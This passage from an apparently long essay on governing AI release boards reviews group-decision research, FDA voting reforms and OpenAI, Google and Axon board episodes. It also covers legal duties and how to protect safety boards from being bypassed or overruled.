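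Pooling the facts could change the decision even without considering how they combine. Suppose a member who has read only the summary would put the chance that Heron is unsafe at 1%, each fact independently triples the odds, and a member objects if the chance is above 10%. One fact raises the chance to about 3%, two raise it to 8%, and all three raise it to 21%. The board therefore votes five to nothing for release if nobody mentions their fact, and five to nothing against if everyone does.

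If each of the three members has an even chance of speaking up, the board hears all three facts only one time in eight. Three times in eight, it hears only two. The member who kept quiet then knows all three facts and may object, but blocking a general release takes two objections. If the board's procedure raised each member's chance of speaking up to 90%, the board would hear all three facts 73% of the time.

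### Polarization and groupthink

Discussion often strengthens the view that most members held at the start, which psychologists call group polarization. In the version of the Stasser and Titus experiment that favoured B, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. They also remembered more of the winning candidate's good points than before. But polarization can also push a group towards the right answer. When everyone had all the facts, support for A, the best candidate, rose from 67% to 85%.

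One explanation is that people hear new arguments for the side they already favour. If five board members each lean towards releasing Heron for a different reason, each will hear four more reasons in the meeting. They may all leave more confident without having seen any new test results.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis gave a better-known account of bad group decisions, based on American foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He argued that a close-knit group with a forceful leader can want agreement so much that members suppress their doubts and take silence for consent. He called this groupthink. It fits some of what happened before the Challenger launch, when Boisjoly kept quiet after his managers overruled him.

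The evidence for groupthink as a general theory is weak. Janis chose cases that he already knew had ended badly, so they don't show how often close-knit groups decide well. Later studies often relied on people's ratings of past decisions. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) points out that the raters' own theories about good decisions may have influenced these ratings, and that such studies hardly allow conclusions about causes. *Group Decision Making*, a Lumen Learning textbook chapter, also notes that some scholars doubt how much groupthink matters in real decisions. A board can use Janis's account as a list of things to watch for, but shouldn't assume that friendly members will decide badly.

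### What happened when the FDA changed how its experts vote

The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions about drugs and medical devices. Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes as they went. Since August of that year they have voted at the same time, mostly by pressing buttons, and given their reasons afterwards. The FDA made the change to stop later voters from following earlier ones.

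Newham and Midjord (2018), in *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, used more than 10,000 votes cast under the two methods to estimate how often experts followed earlier votes. In another version of the work, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, they estimate that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. About 9% of votes under the old method went against the expert's own assessment in this way. The second figure is much lower because even experts who are willing to follow others do so only when the earlier votes conflict with their own view. Both figures depend on a statistical model, since nobody can observe what an expert privately thought.

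In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou examined transcripts of 563 committee meetings from 1999 to 2016. Unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26% after the change, or to 32% after allowing for differences in the products, questions and committees. In the discussions before the votes, members also covered a wider range of subjects, spoke for more equal amounts of time and put more of their questions to each other. Chan and Markou argue that members who can't see their colleagues' votes before casting their own have to find out beforehand what those colleagues think. The wider discussions accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity, so Newham and Midjord's explanation could account for some of the rest.

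The committees' advice also seems to have improved. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, the share later withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons fell from 6 in 70 to 5 in 145. Among those approved without the FDA's most serious warning label, the share that later needed one fell from 33% to 9%. The committees recommended 72% of drugs after the change, compared with 67% before, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

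These results don't prove that the voting method made the advice better. Every committee switched methods at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. Withdrawals were too few to establish a difference, though the fall in new warnings was statistically significant even after adjusting for how long each drug had been on sale. Still, this is the best field evidence for any of the remedies discussed here. It comes from experts making consequential decisions about complicated files, and a release board can copy the method with little effort or expense.

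In the same study, committees whose members had attended more meetings together discussed a wider range of information, perhaps because people find it easier to raise an unusual point among colleagues they know. This is a reason to doubt the simple view that familiarity leads to groupthink.

Members can vote at the same time without keeping their votes secret. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, describe the new method as still open, and link the FDA's preference for open votes partly to suspicions that experts were colluding with drug companies. A release board could collect all the votes before anyone sees them, then record each one with the member's name. A permanently secret ballot would further reduce the pressure on members, but nobody could ask a member to explain a vote. Members who fear removal may still vote against their own judgement,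 a problem covered in "Protecting the board from being bypassed, overruled or replaced".

### Writing things down before the discussion

Asking members to write down their judgements before they talk gives each of them their own view, but writing down a vote isn't enough to make a group choose well. Stasser and Titus, Coffeng and colleagues, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues all had participants privately write down their preferred candidate first, and most groups with information split between members still chose badly.

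Writing down facts would probably help more. In the experiments by Stasser and Titus and by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups whose members all had the full information chose the best candidate 83% and 100% of the time, respectively. If each member of a release board lists the facts that worry them and the secretary sends everyone the combined list, the members get closer to having the full information before they start talking. None of these experiments tested such a list, so this evidence is indirect.

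Members should write down the facts before they vote, since people tend to look for evidence that supports a choice they have already made. The secretary should keep the first votes sealed. In the Schulz-Hardt experiment, one group mentioned no facts. Its members compared preferences, found that they all preferred the same candidate, and chose that candidate.

Participants in these experiments usually had to work from memory. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists memory overload and selective recall among the reasons groups fail. A release board can avoid part of this problem by keeping the evidence file open during the meeting and asking members to cite the page for each fact.

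The wording of the question may matter too. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery, and groups that believed they had enough clues to solve it were more likely to find the culprit than groups that thought they could only make a judgement. "Does the monitor catch an attack split over five conversations?" is a better question for a board than "Are we comfortable with the monitor?", even though the board can't always get a definite answer.

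### Having the chair speak last

If the chair opens the meeting by saying that Heron looks ready, members may hesitate to disagree or may leave out facts that no longer seem important. The chair can avoid this by speaking last, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Broniatowski and Magee studied an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, according to RAPS (2013), a society for people who work in regulation. This happened whether or not members voted simultaneously, so simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of early speakers.

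The study covered one panel and only decisions on which members disagreed, and it didn't test what happens when a chair stays quiet. It also suggests that speaking late is a disadvantage, because the others may have already made up their minds. This matters least for the chair, who has the authority to reopen a subject. The board should rotate the speaking order of the other four members so that the same person isn't always near the end.

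### Giving each member a topic

Members can't all examine every raw test record, so it makes sense to give each one a topic, such as biological weapons or the monitor. Each topic then has someone responsible for finding and reporting the facts. But the experimental evidence that assigning roles helps is weak.

Coffeng and colleagues tried two procedures with their directors. Some groups drew lots so that each member spoke for one candidate, while others filled in a table of every candidate's good and bad points. Only 3 of the 21 groups using either procedure chose the best candidate, compared with 5 of the 21 without one. The difference is too small to show that the procedures did harm, but there was no sign that they helped. The groups that used them still felt they had weighed the pros and cons more carefully. Coffeng and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which assigned advocates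 shared more information but did not make better decisions.

Arguing for a randomly assigned option is different from reporting on a subject one knows well. The FDA study found that committees with a wider range of professions discussed more varied information. This supports having different experts on the board, but not any particular way of assigning work to them. Each member should report facts both for and against the release, because a member assigned to defend one side has a reason to leave out facts that favor the other.

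### A devil's advocate or a sincere dissenter

When a group agrees too readily, sincere disagreement seems to help more than the popular remedy of appointing a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option at the group's request, whatever they believe.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. They formed the groups according to which candidate each student preferred after reading alone, and in most groups they had split the facts among the members.

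| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Disagreed, but all preferred wrong candidates | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 62% (26 of 42) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. These numbers give good support for the benefit of a dissenter who is right, but the benefit of a mistaken one is less certain because the difference only just reached statistical significance. The experimenters also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random, since the groups depended on what the students already preferred.

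This result is relevant to the very worried member discussed in the previous section. Other members may reasonably give that person's objection less weight as evidence, but it could still make them examine the file more carefully. The experiment can't show whether this effect would last through ten releases in a row.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth directly compared sincere dissent with role-played dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. They read arguments that they thought came from other people, but the experimenters had written them. In some groups, one of these people appeared to disagree with the rest, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases, but the devil's advocate mostly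 led participants to think of more reasons for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who participants knew privately agreed with the assigned position, one who they knew disagreed with it, and one whose private view they didn't know. The sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of the advocates. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. These experiments measured the thoughts and solutions that people produced, not whether a group made the right decision.

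In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. According to the paper, this benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to see. Coffeng and colleagues cite a broader review that found that devil's advocates and several similar tools did not reliably improve hidden-profile decisions. A devil's advocate may be better than nothing, but a board shouldn't count one as a real objector.

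If all five members favour a release, the board can look outside its membership for someone who sincerely disagrees. The file already contains objections from staff in their own words, so the chair can invite the employee or outside tester who most strongly opposes the launch to speak to the board in person.

### Imagining that the release went wrong

In a premortem, members imagine that the release has already ended in disaster and write down how it happened. Members of Heron's board might each spend ten minutes explaining why criminals emptied thousands of bank accounts in March. Members can raise doubts this way without opposing the launch, and someone might connect the monitor's weakness with the late identity checks.

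The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies* recommends ten-minute premortems. This is practical advice from a consultancy rather than an experimental finding about group decisions, but a premortem is short enough to be worth trying anyway. The board should treat the failures members imagine as leads to check, because people can invent a convincing disaster that the safeguards would easily prevent.

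### An agenda for three days

A board would normally have up to ten working days to decide. This timetable is for an urgent case in which a board of five has only three working days. It assumes the secretary has confirmed that the file is complete and that members have cleared their diaries.

| Time | What the board does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday** 9:00–16:00 | Members read the main file, and each reads the raw results on one topic | Members don't discuss the file with each other |
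| 16:00–17:00 | Each member writes down worrying facts, questions for staff and a first vote, in that order | Every fact has a page number or a source |
| 17:30 | The secretary sends the facts to all members and the questions to staff | No names, and the votes stay sealed |
| **Tuesday** 9:00–12:00 | The testers answer questions | Their managers stay out of the room |
| 13:00–14:00 | The launch team answers questions | It replies to the list of facts, not just the summary |
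| 14:00–15:00 | The strongest opponent among the staff or outside testers speaks | The person must sincerely oppose the release |
| 15:00–15:30 | Members write a premortem, then read the results aloud | Nobody has to defend a story |
| 15:30–16:00 | The board orders any test that staff can finish overnight | The testers report every result |
| **Wednesday** 9:00–9:30 | The testers present the overnight results | Staff then leave |
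| 9:30–11:30 | Each member reports the facts on their topic | No opinions yet; the file stays open |
| 11:30–13:00 | Members give their opinions and discuss conditions | A different member starts each time; the chair speaks last |
| 14:00–14:15 | Members cast final written votes | The secretary collects all five before reading any aloud |
| 14:15–15:00 | Each member explains their vote | A second vote takes place only if someone raises a new fact |
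| 15:00–17:00 | Members write their reasons, and the secretary sends the decision to management | Nobody edits another member's dissent |

The second vote is needed because, when members vote simultaneously, one of them may first mention an important fact while explaining a vote, after everyone has decided. But a board that can vote again whenever it likes may keep voting until a lone objector gives in. The member who asks for a second vote should therefore have to name the new fact, and the secretary should record both results.

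The board should settle the exact wording of any conditions before the final vote, so that all five members vote on the same proposal. If staff can't answer an important question by Wednesday, members should vote on what management has shown so far rather than approve the release on the promise of a later answer. Blocking the release still takes the same number of votes as in an ordinary review.

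The record should contain the first and final votes, each member's reasons, the conditions, and any unanswered questions. A dissenting member should name the facts behind the objection and the test result that would remove it. For example, if the AI researcher objects because the monitor judges each conversation separately, the engineers know to test it on attacks spread over several conversations and accounts.

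## Protecting the board from being bypassed, overruled or replaced

A careful record of dissent is little use if the company has already launched the model or the dissenters lose their seats before the next review. At OpenAI, a public test went ahead without the safety board's review, and a group of directors lost their seats after using their strongest power. Ethics boards at Google and Axon failed in other ways.

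### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the board's procedures date from 2021 and that GPT-4 was among the models that went through them. But some members of the public seem to have used GPT-4 before the board reviewed it.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, who didn't know what they were using. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, reports that the test bypassed the joint board and that Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice.

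Microsoft's account has changed. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot months before it became notorious in the United States. That same month, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". According to Madhyamam, Microsoft later denied and then confirmed a claim about GPT-4.

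Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the test under oath in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not consider the model itself a huge risk, but thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) recounts that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned the test.

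In the India case, nobody asked the joint board to vote. A company can call something a test even when thousands of outsiders are using it, so the founding rules should treat any use by people outside the company as a release. They should also require the board's consent before the company gives a model to a partner, because once the partner has its own copy, the board depends on the partner's willingness to wait.

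### False clearances and fixed launch dates

A chief executive can also bypass a board by telling staff that a model doesn't need its approval. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". The jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit, but that doesn't settle who was right about the lawyers, because the case was a dispute over OpenAI's move away from its original form (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

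Hagey reports a similar episode from 2022. Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In both cases a written record would have settled the question in minutes. An exemption should count only when the board's secretary has it in writing from the person who granted it.

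A fixed launch date can put pressure on a review even when no one skips it. In 2024, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before safety testing had begun, the Sun Journal reports. Some of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet the date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. A release board can refuse to start its ten-working-day review until the file is complete, and management should know this before it sets a launch date.

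### OpenAI's directors in November 2023

The directors who dismissed Altman had the legal power to do so, but their opponents could defeat them without breaking any rules because the directors could not run the company without its staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Many of them owned shares in OpenAI and expected to sell some soon.

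Some of those who signed were themselves worried about safety. Campbell testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, worked to bring Altman back. 凤凰网科技 reports that she still thinks the company would probably have fallen apart without him. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that she has also argued that AI has too few structural checks. A person can want stronger checks and still oppose using one that seems likely to destroy the company.

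In March 2024 OpenAI announced the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's removal to lost trust, not safety concerns. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Outsiders can't check the firm's reasoning because, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article, the investigation produced no written report.

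Trust and safety may also be harder to separate than that conclusion suggests. Tech Brew reports that the directors accused Altman of, among other things, deceiving them about safety protocols. A director who can't trust what the chief executive says about safety approvals has lost a way of keeping models safe.

The case is still an imperfect guide to what would happen if a board refused a release. Delaying Heron for a month would leave the chief executive in charge and the staff in their jobs, so it would probably provoke a much smaller revolt. The directors also gave employees very little explanation, which made it easy to assume the worst. A release board should have a short statement for staff ready on the day it refuses, giving the main reason and the test result that would change the board's mind.

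### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and shut it down about a week later. Schuett and colleagues attribute this to opposition to some of its members. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against one of them, the president of a conservative think tank. The council never reviewed anything, and Google could close it without anyone else's consent. It might have lasted longer if Google had asked employees about the candidates first, though a company that drops every unpopular candidate will end up with a timid board.

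Axon kept its board but ignored its advice. The board had operated for three years, and shortly before the announcement about schools, a majority had advised against even a limited police trial of taser-equipped drones. Axon paused the drone project after the resignations, so resigning had some effect, but the members could do it only once. Schuett and colleagues note that later that year Axon set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. Axon chose the new council's terms after learning what the old board would object to.

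Both bodies were only advisory, so these cases are weak evidence of how a company would treat a board with an approval right. They do show that a board can disappear even when nobody has established that it did its job badly.

### How fear of removal silences members

The threat of removal can keep board members from dissenting even if the chief executive never removes anyone. Vincent Warther modelled this in *Board effectiveness and board dissent* (1998). In the model, directors privately learn something about how well the manager is doing and then vote on whether to keep the manager. If too few vote against the manager to force a departure, the manager stays and can eject the dissenters. A director with bad news therefore has to guess whether colleagues have bad news too, and whether they will admit it. As a result, directors may all vote for a manager whom several of them doubt, and open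 dissent appears mainly when things are going very badly.

The same reasoning applies to a five-member release board where two objections block a launch. Suppose Heron is unsafe and each member independently has a 60% chance of finding a good reason to object. A member who objects alone fails to stop the launch and may lose their seat. The table shows what happens if members begin to withhold some of their objections.

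| Share of objections that members voice | Chance that an objector stands alone | Unsafe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 91% |
| Half | 24% | 47% |
| A quarter | 52% | 16% |

When board members voice all their objections, an objector is rarely alone and has little to fear. But once members voice only half of their objections, an objector is alone about a quarter of the time, which gives everyone more reason to stay quiet. Members who speak up can also make it safer for others to do so, so protecting one or two members might make the rest more willing to object.

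Warther's model is hard to test in most countries because companies rarely publish how each director voted. But listed companies in China have had to disclose independent directors' dissents since the mid-2000s. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna used these records in *Independent directors' dissent on boards* (2016). They found that independent directors were more likely to dissent after the board chair who had appointed them had left. Dissent also clustered in the last 60 days before a director or a chair left. Directors who dissented were more likely to drop out of the market for board seats.

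This pattern is close to what the model predicts. Directors spoke up when they had less to lose, and those who did seem to have suffered for it. But some of the timing could have another explanation. A director who dissents in May and leaves in June may have dissented because the job was ending, or left because of the dissent. Either would be bad for a company that wants frank directors.

Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), which covers votes from 2004 to 2012. They compared how directors on the same board voted on the same proposals, so differences between companies can't explain the results. Directors with more of a career to protect, such as younger ones, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later gained more outside positions and were less likely to be punished by regulators.

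The two studies disagree about whether dissent helps directors' careers, possibly because the effect depends on how well known the dissenters are and who is watching. Neither study captures objections that directors never voiced, and most of the votes concerned ordinary business such as loans and appointments. Still, both suggest that members respond to what they expect to happen to them afterwards. Under the single fixed term proposed earlier, every member would serve the whole term with no reappointment to lose, a position that the directors in Ma and Khanna's study often reached only at the end of their time on the board.

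The Chinese results also affect how much management should know about individual votes. Hiding names from the chief executive would make it harder to punish an objector, but it would also remove any reward for a good reputation. As a compromise, the secretary could give management the decision, the vote count and the reasons, and release how each member voted when that member's term ends. On a board of five, a chief executive will often guess who objected anyway, so this can't replace protection against removal.

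### What each protection can stop

**Powers in the company's charter.** If a safety board's powers come from an ordinary resolution, the directors can remove them at one meeting. OpenAI's corporation and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware normally requires the directors and then the shareholders to approve a charter change. The directors therefore can't normally remove powers in the charter on their own, but they can if the main shareholders agree. Stokel-Walker reports that changing Anthropic's governance structure takes substantial agreement from several parties. The right of Anthropic's trustees to approve some Risk Reports lacks that protection because it appears in a safety policy that the directors can amend.

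Members of a release board should be removable only for cause. Delaware's default rule lets a majority of shareholders remove a director without giving a reason, unless the directors' terms are staggered. For a release board, the company should list the acceptable causes in advance, such as leaking secrets, hiding a conflict of interest or missing three reviews in a year. It should also state that how a member votes is never a cause, and have someone outside management decide disputes over removal. These rules also protect members who neglect their work, which is a good reason to limit terms.

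**Notice to an outside authority.** OpenAI's agreement with California already requires notice of changes to the safety committee's authority. A stronger version would also cover the removal of a member and every decision to override a refusal. Notice stops the company from acting in secret and gives the outside authority time to object, but it does little if nobody in the office that receives it understands frontier models.

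A company can weaken a board without changing its formal powers by leaving it without staff to read the files. To prevent this, the board could hire two or three full-time staff itself and have a budget fixed for several years. Without them, members can vote but may not know what to ask. The board also needs the access rights described earlier, because a budget doesn't help if management withholds the raw results.

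**Technical control over the release.** The company could configure its servers to offer a model to customers only if the model's file carries two digital signatures, one from the engineers and one from the board's secretary. Each signature depends on the contents of the file, so an approval for one version of Heron wouldn't work for another. The secretary could sign minor updates within a range the board has already approved, and staff could always return to an older signed version in an emergency.

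Engineers who control the servers could still switch off the check. But a chief executive who wanted to launch Heron on Tuesday without a vote would need their help, and the system could alert the board when they switched it off. A check on OpenAI's servers would not have stopped Microsoft from testing a model it already had, so the check would also have to run on partners' computers, under a contract that forbids them to remove it.

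**Protected reporting.** Every other protection depends on the board finding out that it has been bypassed. In the Indian case, a director learned this from an employee in a hallway. Employees should be able to reach the board's secretary directly, and the company should not be able to punish them or cancel their shares for it. A reporting form on the company's website is not enough. Schuett and colleagues say that employees have to trust the board, and that at least one member should have experience with whistleblowers. They also point out that an ethics board can hear about dangerous technical details without the information leaving the company or its contractors.

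None of these protections would have saved OpenAI's directors in 2023, because 700 people wanted to leave the company and no charter could have forced them to stay.

### Evidence from banks and NASA

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied a similar problem at large American banks in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). The people making profitable loans may prefer to ignore the chief risk officer's warnings. Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It included whether the risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was.

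Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better share performance during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a high score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses the next. This supports giving a safety body status and resources as well as a title. But cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and make safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this statistically, but it is hard to do completely. The study also measures losses to the bank, while a release board worries mostly about losses to other people.

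In 2003 NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board, because foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The investigators wanted to stop the same managers from both trying to meet a launch date and deciding which safety rules they could set aside.

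The reformed system faced a test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery. They wanted to redesign parts of the fuel tank that could still shed foam. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because they thought any damage would threaten the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter on the space station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

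Scolese and O'Connor failed the test of real power used here, since they could not stop the launch. But both kept their jobs, and Scolese was later promoted. This was a large improvement on the night before Challenger's last flight. The objectors formally voted no, and the person who overruled them knew exactly what they feared and had to take responsibility for the decision. The safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, because most flights with a serious flaw also land safely.

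A company that refuses to give its release board a final veto could at least copy this. To override the board, the chief executive would have to do so personally and in writing, answer each objection, and send the decision to the full board of directors before the launch. Such a board would be weaker than one with a veto but much stronger than Axon's.

### What the law adds

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's most serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The court did so because the complaint plausibly alleged that the directors had no system for overseeing food safety, with no committee for it and no regular schedule for discussing it.

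A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, Boeing's directors had no committee in charge of aircraft safety and had not demanded regular safety reports from management. The court let the claim proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

An AI company would probably face a similar claim if its model helped cause a disaster and its directors had never discussed the danger. This gives directors a personal reason to want a release board, a complete file and good minutes, but less reason to refuse a launch. The duty is mainly to have a monitoring system and not deliberately ignore its warnings, so directors who read a frightening report and approve Heron in good faith would probably be safe. Shareholders also sue on the company's behalf after the damage is done.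 Neither case reached a final judgment at trial.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that covers internal governance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. The law doesn't require a release board or a veto, but if a developer's framework requires the board's consent for a release, skipping the board breaks the law as well as company policy.

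The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small next to the $2 billion the hypothetical Heron launch might earn. The company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law's protection for employees may matter more. Developers can't retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly pass the reports to officers and directors. An engineer outside the safety teams might not qualify for all of these protections, so a company could extend them to everyone.

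The European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to the design of a board. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make a committee of directors, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. They also agree to give the people who handle those risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, and not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns with the authorities. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding and carries fines. But the code does not require the committee to have the power to stop a release.

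The White House accord of September 2026 is less demanding and has no legal force. Mascellino reports that President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord did not originally have any deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan lists them:

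- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold the board committee's compliance meeting.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord could still help a release board, because the auditors' reports would make directors less dependent on the chief executive for information. The task force might also add some pressure. It has told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But a company that bypassed its own release board would not break the accord.

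### The objection that nobody could remove a bad board

Making a board hard to overrule also makes it hard to correct. Five unelected members could keep a useful medical model off the market because they misread a test or enjoy blocking releases. The company might also capture some members, and a rule allowing removal only for cause would then protect them. Members would still receive their fees even if a bad mistake of theirs harmed customers and patients.

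Research on ordinary companies gives this some support. *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2009) examined six provisions that protect managers and directors from shareholders, such as staggered terms and limits on changing the bylaws. Companies with more of these provisions had lower market values relative to their assets, and their shares earned less during the 1990s. As with the studies of board size, market value is a poor measure of a safety board, which exists partly to protect people who own no shares. But safety experts may also stop trying if their positions are secure.

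A release board has much less power than a board of directors. It can keep a model at its present stage, but it can't launch one, spend the company's money or choose the chief executive. A mistaken refusal usually costs some months of sales, and management can come back with better evidence the following week, but a mistaken release of the weights can't be undone. So it makes sense to protect refusals more strongly than approvals, and to let the board of directors stop a release that the release board has approved.

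Leaving the board unprotected would not make release decisions democratic. If the chief executive can overrule or replace the members at will, the decision returns to one person, whom the public did not elect either and who usually gains from the launch. At Anthropic, the other shareholders would have trouble correcting the chief executive because the founders can outvote them.

These replies don't justify giving anyone a seat for life. With a single term, a bad member leaves within five years, and written reasons let others judge whether the members are doing the work. The company could also allow an override, as long as it is slow and public. For example, two-thirds of the directors who are neither executives nor large shareholders could overturn a refusal after giving the outside authority ten working days' notice. The reasons would be published once the model is on sale. The override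 should not cover steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights.

The rules will need changes too, since nobody designing a board in 2026 can foresee what models will do in 2031. The company could review the board's powers every two years and apply any changes only to models whose files the board has not yet received. Otherwise, a chief executive who expects the board to block a release could change the rules before it decides.

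## Judging a board that has never refused a release

Suppose the board that reviews Heron has all of these protections, and in two and a half years it has examined twenty releases and approved every one. Critics call it a rubber stamp. The chief executive replies that the company submits only models that are ready. The approvals alone don't show who is right, because a good board and a useless one could both have approved all twenty.

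### How often other bodies refuse

Most bodies that review other people's plans seldom refuse them. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Directors disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed. On 99% of issues, management gave them only one option.

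Those directors still did more than approve things, and counting only refusals would have missed most of it. They asked for more information on about 8% of issues and took some initiative on about 8%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or declined to vote with the chief executive.

Research ethics committees, which must approve studies on people before they start, show the same pattern more strongly. *Research Involving Human Subjects* (Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum, 1978) found that American committees asked for changes or more information on roughly half of the proposals they reviewed, but rejected fewer than one in a hundred.

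Disagreement is more common at the FDA. The agency departed from about 22% of the recommendations its advisory committees made between 2008 and 2015, according to *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019). In about three-quarters of those cases, it was stricter than the advisers. The FDA has its own scientists, so it can form a view without relying on the committee. It also tends to ask committees about difficult cases, where disagreement is more likely.

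The right refusal rate for a release board depends on which releases it reviews. A board that sees every minor update should refuse very few, while one that sees only new frontier models should probably refuse a larger share.

### Four explanations for a clean record

The chief executive may be right that the proposals were good, but that alone rarely explains a record with no refusals, because boards also block some safe models by mistake. The five-member board in the earlier example, which blocks a release if two members object, wrongly stops 8% of safe models. Even if all twenty models were safe, it would approve all of them only about 18% of the time.

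Management may also have anticipated the board's refusals. A chief executive who knows that the board won't accept Heron without a better monitor will build the monitor before submitting the file. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), the political scientist Charles Cameron argues that the veto similarly influenced many bills that American presidents signed, because Congress made concessions to avoid it. Presidents vetoed only two or three of every hundred bills between 1945 and 1992, but about one in five of the most important bills passed while the other party controlled Congress.

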